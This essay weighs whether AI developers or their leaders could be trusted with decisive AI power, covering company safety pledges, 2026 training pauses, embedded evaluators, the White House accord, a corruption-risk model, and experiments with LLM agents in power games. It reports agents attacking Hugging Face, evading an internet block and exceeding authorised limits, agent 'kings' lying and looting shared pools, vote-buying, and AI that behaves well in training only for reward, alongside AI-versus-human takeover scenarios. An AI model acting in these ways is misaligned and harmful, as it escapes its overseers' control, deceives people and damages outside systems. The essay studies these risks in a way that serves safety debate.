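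Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that they then turned into a business. The trial ended on 18 May 2026. An advisory jury of nine found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that the jury was unanimous and took less than two hours.

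IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that the case was decided on a deadline, so the court never had to settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether OpenAI kept them. Musk said he would appeal. If even a very wealthy co-founder could not get a court to rule on the question, ordinary members of the public have little hope of enforcing a founding promise years later.

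### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Several OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who gradually gain the right to choose a majority of its board. The trustees can resist a chief executive or a few investors, but Anthropic said at the time that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

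Anthropic's best-known promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anybody else to act. It added that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the higher-level protections. It cited a RAND report's conclusion that the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently achievable. According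 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive also told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, though the company says the goals are not "hard commitments". It must also publish regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some cases, let outside experts review those reports.

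These reasons are partly reasonable. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful companies carried on, the world might be no safer. But Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. The company says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it gave up the promise before its hardest test. Anthropic was open about the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old text. But changing the policy was also easy, and Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May.

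The newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In principle, that makes the policy stricter when Anthropic has a decisive advantage than when the race is close. But Anthropic would judge how far ahead it was, and it could rewrite the policy again.

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This is probably the best evidence in the company's favour, because Anthropic gave up business to limit what a powerful customer could do to other people. However, the refusal also won it admirers, and limiting a customer's power is easier than limiting one's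 own.

### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents that was supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent in training got round a block on internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

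Anthropic had its own incidents, including test models that broke into three organisations' systems. In late August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable so that safety work can keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

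In November Anthropic put off the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from that month to January. It said it would wait longer if its security and alignment were still not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. No policy required the delay, so Anthropic did more than it had been willing to promise in February.

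Both companies were spending time and money on caution while rivals kept working. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq that month after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would hardly have announced a delay then, although the shares rose 5% that day.

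There are also reasons to doubt the companies' restraint. OpenAI paused only after its agents had done damage, and according to Prothom Alo, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about a separate incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing their most advanced models, and Anthropic launched two in November itself, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report on a Bulgarian news site. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days. Reuters noted this gap, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

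The 2026 pauses show that both companies will sometimes put caution ahead of speed, but they are also weak evidence of whether the companies' leaders would share control of a system that worked perfectly. A company stops training when its AI does things nobody asked for. Someone who planned to rule through AI would pause for the same faults, because they would want obedient systems at least as much as a well-meaning developer would.

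Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The company would decide for itself when that condition was met, much like revolutionaries who promise to hand over power when the danger has passed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why the company would notice in time, or why it would then stop.

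### Safeguards that do not depend on character

If promises are only as good as the people who made them, safeguards should be judged by whether a leader who had changed his mind could remove them. Most existing ones were designed for companies that have rivals and obey the law:

| Safeguard | Who could undo it | Would it outlast a decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside a company | The company that let them in | Probably not, though they might warn others first |
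| Trustees or a nonprofit that choose the board | Shareholders or the directors, subject to state officials and courts | Only while the company still obeys courts |
| AI trained to refuse to help seize power | Whoever controls its training | Possibly, if nobody can retrain it in secret |
| Several independent groups with equally capable AI | No one group alone | It is meant to prevent the advantage from arising |
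| Laws that let officials halt training | The legislature, or a government that stops enforcing them | Only if the state can still compel the company |
| The White House accord | Any company that signed it | No |

Anthropic has the most developed outside audit. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, access much like that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. The team can't access details of the models' architecture, customers' data or legally privileged material.

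This is much more than any outsider had before. But Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and each company chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. thezvi still thinks the companies have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect.

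Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. An AI company can remove its evaluators, however, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors. METR's main power is to publish its findings, which would hurt a company that needed customers and feared regulators but would do little to one with a decisive advantage. Evaluators are therefore most useful before a company gains that advantage, when they could show governments and rivals that its lead was becoming dangerous.

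### AI that refuses to help

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for how their models should behave. In its constitution, Anthropic instructs Claude never to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, one of a few absolute rules that no argument should override. Anthropic also instructs Claude more broadly to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. In its Model Spec, OpenAI states that humanity should control how AI is used, and promises not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or to weaken people's participation in civic life.

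An AI trained to refuse such orders would restore some of the protection that obedient AI removes. This safeguard might become more effective as AI improves, while boards and evaluators would find it harder to keep up.

Whoever controls a model's training can change its rules, and AI companies regularly revise the documents that set them. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-purpose Claude models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The constitution says Claude should not resist correction through the company's official channels. Claude should stop helping a single executive who tries to bypass those channels, but this would not protect against a bad decision that the whole leadership agreed on.

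A good reason to leave the company this power is that nobody can yet verify what values a model has acquired, and developers need to be able to fix mistakes. An AI that nobody could retrain might block a tyrant, but it might also block the repair of a dangerous fault. Training doesn't always work, and a written rule doesn't prove how a model will behave. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went after targets nobody had asked them to attack.

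Forethought recommends measures to make such rules harder to remove quietly. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to help build hidden loyalties into their successors. Independent teams should check models, training data and code for such loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from accessing a version without safeguards. Developers should also share their most capable systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access.

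Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It thinks some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, would survive because no leader could drop them alone. It also argues that many leaders would only consider seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity. This fits the experiments in which more people took extra money when the researchers offered a bigger prize. The argument is weaker for a leader who already wants power and is prepared to spend years removing obstacles.

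Seth Herd's objection to wide distribution applies to sharing capable systems. Sharing them only with a few groups that a public authority had screened would be safer than releasing them to everyone, but somebody would have to choose the groups.

### The White House accord and the case for law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the other three. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should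 police themselves.

A public promise by six direct competitors has some value, because each can complain if another falls short. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies also agreed to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That commitment addresses AI that escapes control but not a leader with bad intentions, since a model that carried out a coup exactly as its owner wished would be behaving as intended.

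The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later, and Amodei now wants that to happen. Under his November proposals, public authorities could halt the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, and independent evaluators would have a legal right to be present. Anthropic cancelled its own pledge to pause, but a company could escape such a law only by persuading legislators to change it, defying the courts or becoming strong enough to ignore them.

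A law would do much less to restrain a government that held the advantage itself, because the government's own officials would enforce it. For that case, Forethought advises avoiding a single central AI project unless other dangers make it necessary, buying military AI from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Presidents and generals would have to accept these limits while they still needed other people's cooperation, and some would take the limits as an insult to their good intentions.

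## How long good intentions might last: a worked estimate

A president or founder who resented such limits might reply that their own good intentions would last. Nobody can measure how long good intentions last in someone with a decisive advantage, but a short calculation based on the four premises behind trusting a single actor helps show which assumptions matter most. All the inputs are illustrative, and the true values could be very different.

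### One ruler whom nobody can remove

Suppose an actor has an 80% chance of a good start, meaning that their intentions are good and survive the moment of gaining power. This covers the first two premises. For the third, suppose that a good ruler has a 2% chance each year of turning bad and never recovers. The chance that the ruler is still good after *t* years is

*g* × (1 − *h*)ᵗ

Here *g* is the chance of a good start and *h* is the yearly chance of turning bad. If *g* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.02, the chance that a ruler still has good intentions after 20 years is 0.8 × 0.98²⁰, or about 53%. After 100 years it is about 11%. The fourth premise is that good intentions lead to good outcomes. If that holds for three in four well-meaning rulers, the chance of good government is about 40% after 20 years and 8% after 100.

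The yearly risk may not stay the same. If secure power improves people, as Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), the risk should fall with time. If years of flattery make each lapse easier than the last, it should rise. Small differences in the trend matter a great deal over a century:

| Yearly risk of turning bad | Still good after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
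|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every ten years | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year | 44% | 8% | Under 1% |

If the risk halves every ten years, most of the danger comes in the first two decades, and a ruler who gets through them will probably stay good. The 20% of rulers who started bad are still bad in this estimate, though Herd expects many of them to improve. If a bad ruler had a 1% chance each year of becoming good, and a good ruler had a constant 2% chance each year of turning bad, a ruler would be good about a third of the time in the long run.

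The average yearly risk that a good ruler turns bad could fall even if nobody's character improved. Suppose half of the good rulers have a 0.5% yearly risk and half have a 3.5% risk. The average starts at 2%, then falls as the higher-risk rulers turn bad and the lower-risk ones remain. After 100 years, about 25% of all rulers would still be good, compared with 11% if every good ruler had a 2% risk.

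### Adding a way to remove bad rulers

Now suppose that other people have a 25% chance each year of removing a bad ruler. Each replacement has an 80% chance of being good, as the original ruler did. Good rulers still have a 2% chance of turning bad each year.

Let *G* be the chance that the ruler is good in some distant year, and *r* the yearly chance of removing a bad one. In the long run *G* settles at a steady level, so the yearly chance that a good ruler turns bad must equal the yearly chance that a good ruler replaces a bad one:

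*h* × *G* = *r* × *g* × (1 − *G*)

Solving for *G* gives

*G* = *rg* / (*h* + *rg*)

With these inputs, *rg* is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and 0.2 / 0.22 is about 91%. Counting years gives the same result. A period of good rule lasts 50 years on average. A bad ruler lasts four years on average, but one replacement in five is also bad, so a period of bad rule lasts five. Rule is therefore good for 50 of every 55 years, or about 91% of the time.

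The first ruler's character has no effect on this long-run figure. Changing the inputs one at a time shows what does:

| Inputs | Long-run chance of a good ruler |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 91% |
| Each new ruler has a 50% chance of being good | 86% |
| Good rulers turn bad at 4% a year | 83% |
| Others remove a bad ruler with 5% probability a year | 67% |
| Others remove a bad ruler with 1% probability a year | 29% |
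| Nobody can remove a bad ruler | 0% |

Suppose much better vetting raises the chance of choosing a good ruler from 50% to 80%. If removal works well, this adds only five percentage points to the chance of good rule. If nobody can remove the ruler, it raises that chance by more than half in every year.

The formula leaves out several costs, beginning with wrongful removal. If others also remove good rulers with probability *w* each year, the result is approximately

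*G* = *rg* / (*h* + *w*(1 − *g*) + *rg*)

With *w* at 5%, the long-run chance falls from 91% to 87%. If people removed good rulers as often as bad ones, the chance would be 74%, lower than the 80% for a new ruler but far above the 11% for a sole ruler after a century.

The harm that bad rulers do before anyone removes them could be a bigger problem. Suppose that each year a bad ruler has a 10% chance of doing something nobody can repair, such as releasing a weapon that kills most people. The probability of such an act within a century is about 87% if nobody can remove the ruler, and still about 52% if the yearly chance of removal is 25%. A system that has a good ruler 91% of the time could therefore still end in disaster, so limits on what any ruler can do still matter.

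### When one ruler would beat several

The formula also leaves out conflict. The 91% figure assumes that power is divided, because a ruler with a decisive advantage can't, by definition, be removed. If power is divided among several groups with comparable AI, they might go to war.

Suppose that they have the same yearly chance of a catastrophic war every year, and that such a war would be exactly as bad as permanent bad rule. One can then work out how high the risk of war would have to be before a single ruler did better:

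| Sole ruler's yearly risk of turning bad | Break-even yearly war risk over 20 years | Break-even yearly war risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Starts at 2% and halves every ten years | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year | 3.6% | 7.1% |

If both risks stay constant, the choice over a long period depends mostly on which is higher. If Herd is right that the ruler's risk falls quickly, then over a century even a 0.5% yearly chance of war would be enough to favour one ruler. These figures would change if one outcome were much worse than the other. War deserves more weight if it would kill everyone while a bad ruler would leave most people alive, and less if a bad ruler would torture people or wipe them out.

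The case for one trusted actor is therefore strongest if outsiders can confirm its good intentions, the risk of corruption drops early, and a surprise attack with AI would usually succeed. The case for several actors is stronger if intentions are hard to judge, corruption continues or speeds up, defence is easy, and bad rulers can be removed without a war. That case is much weaker if removal is slow or unreliable, since removing bad rulers at 1% a year leaves only a 29% long-run chance of a good ruler.

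Divided power might not last, either. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) worried that power could become concentrated again after a struggle that favoured bad people. The chance that the resulting sole ruler started out good would then be much lower than 80%.

People who favour a single winner can add that a human takeover would end the race to build AI, and so prevent some AI takeovers. If a human takeover lost a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover lost all of it, the human takeover would be the better bet whenever it prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely. But the prospect of winning everything makes people race harder, and a disloyal AI could offer to help greedy people against their rivals. Allowing human takeovers might therefore make an AI takeover more likely.

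### Published guesses

Other published guesses are much gloomier than Herd's 1–10% chance of a very bad outcome. In an online discussion of whether people could be trusted with such power, one participant guessed that over half of the general population either is already malevolent or would be corrupted by it, and that more than half of the rest would make enormous mistakes despite good intentions. Together, the two guesses imply that fewer than 25% of people could hold the power safely.

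Malevolent traits explain only a small part of that first guess. The participant estimated that about 6% of people are narcissists, 4% are sadists, and 8% to 10% have at least one malevolent trait, so corruption would have to account for another 40% or more. They pointed out that social media and drugs already derail many people, and that a ruler with a superintelligence could alter their own mind or do anything to anyone without being punished. A ruler who wanted to be a hero might create miserable people to rescue. Another might impose a religion or ideology on everyone and realize too late that it was a mistake.

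The participant also guessed that the odds of having such traits were about five times as high among people who come to lead AI projects as among the public. If 10% of the public have these traits, about 36% of those leaders would. That share is much higher than the weak correlations among ordinary managers would suggest.

A more pessimistic view, from an academic article, is that somebody will almost certainly misuse intent-aligned AI catastrophically in time. It relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between the risk of moving into a new situation and the risk of staying in it. AI that pursues its own goals is dangerous mainly during the transition, because most of the danger disappears once developers learn to align AI reliably. AI that obeys its operator remains dangerous for as long as it exists, because the operator's intentions can change or a new operator can take over.

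This conclusion follows if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, however low. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% after a thousand years and 99% after 4,600. But it does not follow if the risk halves every ten years, because the total risk then never gets close to 100%. Herd and the article therefore disagree mainly about whether the risk keeps falling, and the evidence from long-serving rulers can't settle that.

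These numbers are also weak because no ruler has had a superintelligence, so nobody can check them against a record. People also use words such as "corrupted" and "good" differently. One forecaster might count a ruler who left everyone rich but without a vote as a success, while another might count the same ruler as a failure. Treating rulers as either good or bad hides such cases.

Small errors in the yearly risk matter as well. With an 80% chance of a good start, a yearly risk of 0.5% leaves a 48% chance that the ruler is still good after a century, while a risk of 4% leaves about 1%. Over 200 combined years of rule, we would expect roughly one ruler to turn bad at the lower risk and about eight at the higher. Telling the two risks apart would not take an enormous record, but the record would have to come from people with comparable power. So I would not use any of these percentages to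 choose a ruler. They are more useful for showing that being able to remove a ruler matters most over long periods, and that a claim to be trustworthy forever depends on the yearly risk falling almost to zero.

### Would AI rule be any better?

The academic article's remedy is AI that takes orders from no single person and works more like a public institution that lasts for generations. That raises the question of whether AI might hold power more safely than people do. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would do less harm.

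Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in people whenever these helped them survive and reproduce, and ordinary life still rewards some selfish behaviour. Developers can reward AI for being kind and honest, watch it far more closely than society can watch a person, and avoid deliberately teaching it sadism or a desire for revenge. He thinks current models are nicer and more patient than most people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than people do.

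But we can't learn much from the average about an actor that seizes power. A person who does so probably has worse traits than most people, and an AI that does so has escaped its developers' control, which suggests that something went wrong in training. Davidson thinks the second point counts heavily against AI. We know roughly what people want, but AI values could vary much more than human values, so the worst ones might be further from anything we would accept.

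He then partly withdraws the point, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts human control and respects the law, and only partly on whether its goals are good. Developers might teach it kindness without teaching it deference. Davidson also concedes that a person who was already secure would have less reason to mistreat others, which is close to Herd's view. And he worries that future AI will learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing work on time, which could leave it with goals that waste much of the future.

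Davidson also posted the argument on the discussion site LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, and several replies challenged it. The commenter evhub thought it holds only if alignment turns out to be easy, and expected newer training methods that reward results to make alignment harder. Others pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. A capable AI might also behave well throughout training because good behaviour earns rewards, regardless of what it would do once it had power. Its good behaviour today would then be as weak a sign of its intentions as that of a Brazilian mayor seeking re-election.

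The commenters disagreed most about how bad the worst outcomes would be. One argued that an AI with unintended goals would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants that. Another replied that conquerors such as Hitler spared people partly because they needed them, and shared cousin_it's worry that a ruler might replace people. A third thought human rule would be easier to recover from because people can die or change their minds, though a human ruler could ask a superintelligence how to prevent both.

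This last point matters for the calculations because recovery needs someone or something that can remove or change the ruler. If neither kind of ruler can be removed, the comparison depends on the chance that each starts out good and the yearly risk afterwards. One commenter suggested appointing an AI whose mind could not change, since power could not corrupt it. Its *h* in the formula would be zero, so after about 34 years even an AI with a 40% chance of having good values would be more likely to have them than the illustrative human ruler. But a fixed AI would also keep its mistakes, and it could behave differently once it had power if nobody had tested it in that position.

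In the same discussion, someone had asked Claude Sonnet 3.6 about serving as a temporary guardian of humanity. Its answer included a concern that power might corrupt its values and a wish for extensive checks. This is weak evidence about what a model would do, because the answer was only a self-description in a conversation.

### What AI agents have done with power

Experiments give better evidence than a model's description of itself, although so far they involve small games with imaginary money. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game, which economists use to measure human generosity. Most models usually split the money equally, which is more than people typically give. When models split it unequally, they mostly gave away more than half, although a Qwen model was more often selfish.

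The results also depended on details that should not matter. A Gemini model was far more generous when the researchers wrote "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". The models also lose nothing by being generous, since they can't spend the money. The equal splits may reflect what training taught the models to say about fairness more than what they would do with a resource they could use.

Models behaved much worse in a longer game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) put four copies of a model in charge of a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each copy could take up to $30 a round. The money left in the pool then doubled, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each copy earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained, so leaving money in the pool was better for the group.

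Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others took, and a "king" could also take everything left. In a final version, the king could lie about the size of the pool. Compared with games among equals, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell across 11 models by 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie. The average fall was 65%.

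Much of this looks like bad judgment as well as greed. A king who took the whole $120 at once would earn only $40. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents earned about $1,030 in total when the agents were equal and $42 when one was king, so the king lost out too. Yet when Borah asked six of the models directly whether restraint paid more over several rounds, each answered correctly at least 92% of the time. They could recognise the sensible policy and still not follow it when they had power.

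GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash were exceptions and kept the pool going in every game with an honest king. But in the successful games that Borah traced in detail, with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, like a mayor in a final term. These results come from only five runs per setup and may depend on the wording of the instructions. They are also ambiguous in the same way as the student experiments, because a king has more options than a boss and can do more damage with the same motives.

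Giving an agent authority can also help a group. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents who chose how much to pay into a common fund. In some versions, a manager could see each contribution and punish or reward the others, and the group held an election every five rounds. Agents based on Grok 3 contributed something 16% of the time without a manager and every time with one.

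More models also offered private deals, often promising rewards for votes, when the manager was paid. Two of the six did so when the manager had no salary, and five did when the manager earned five extra tokens a round. Some agents that had kept their promises broke a few when punishment became anonymous, but their rates of broken promises rose by only a few percentage points. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials of each setup and did not estimate how much results varied between trials, so the small differences may be due to chance.

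Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept the same manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed manager in 4 of 48. The mixed groups may have had little reason to change, since they were cooperating almost perfectly. But Seyedin and colleagues found that challengers split the vote, which let managers stay without majority support.

This matters for AI rule because copies of one model may share the same faults and blind spots. The removal formula assumes that others notice a bad ruler and that the replacement is drawn independently. If copies of the ruler did the voting and supplied the candidates, the chance of removal could be close to zero, and any replacement would probably have the same faults.
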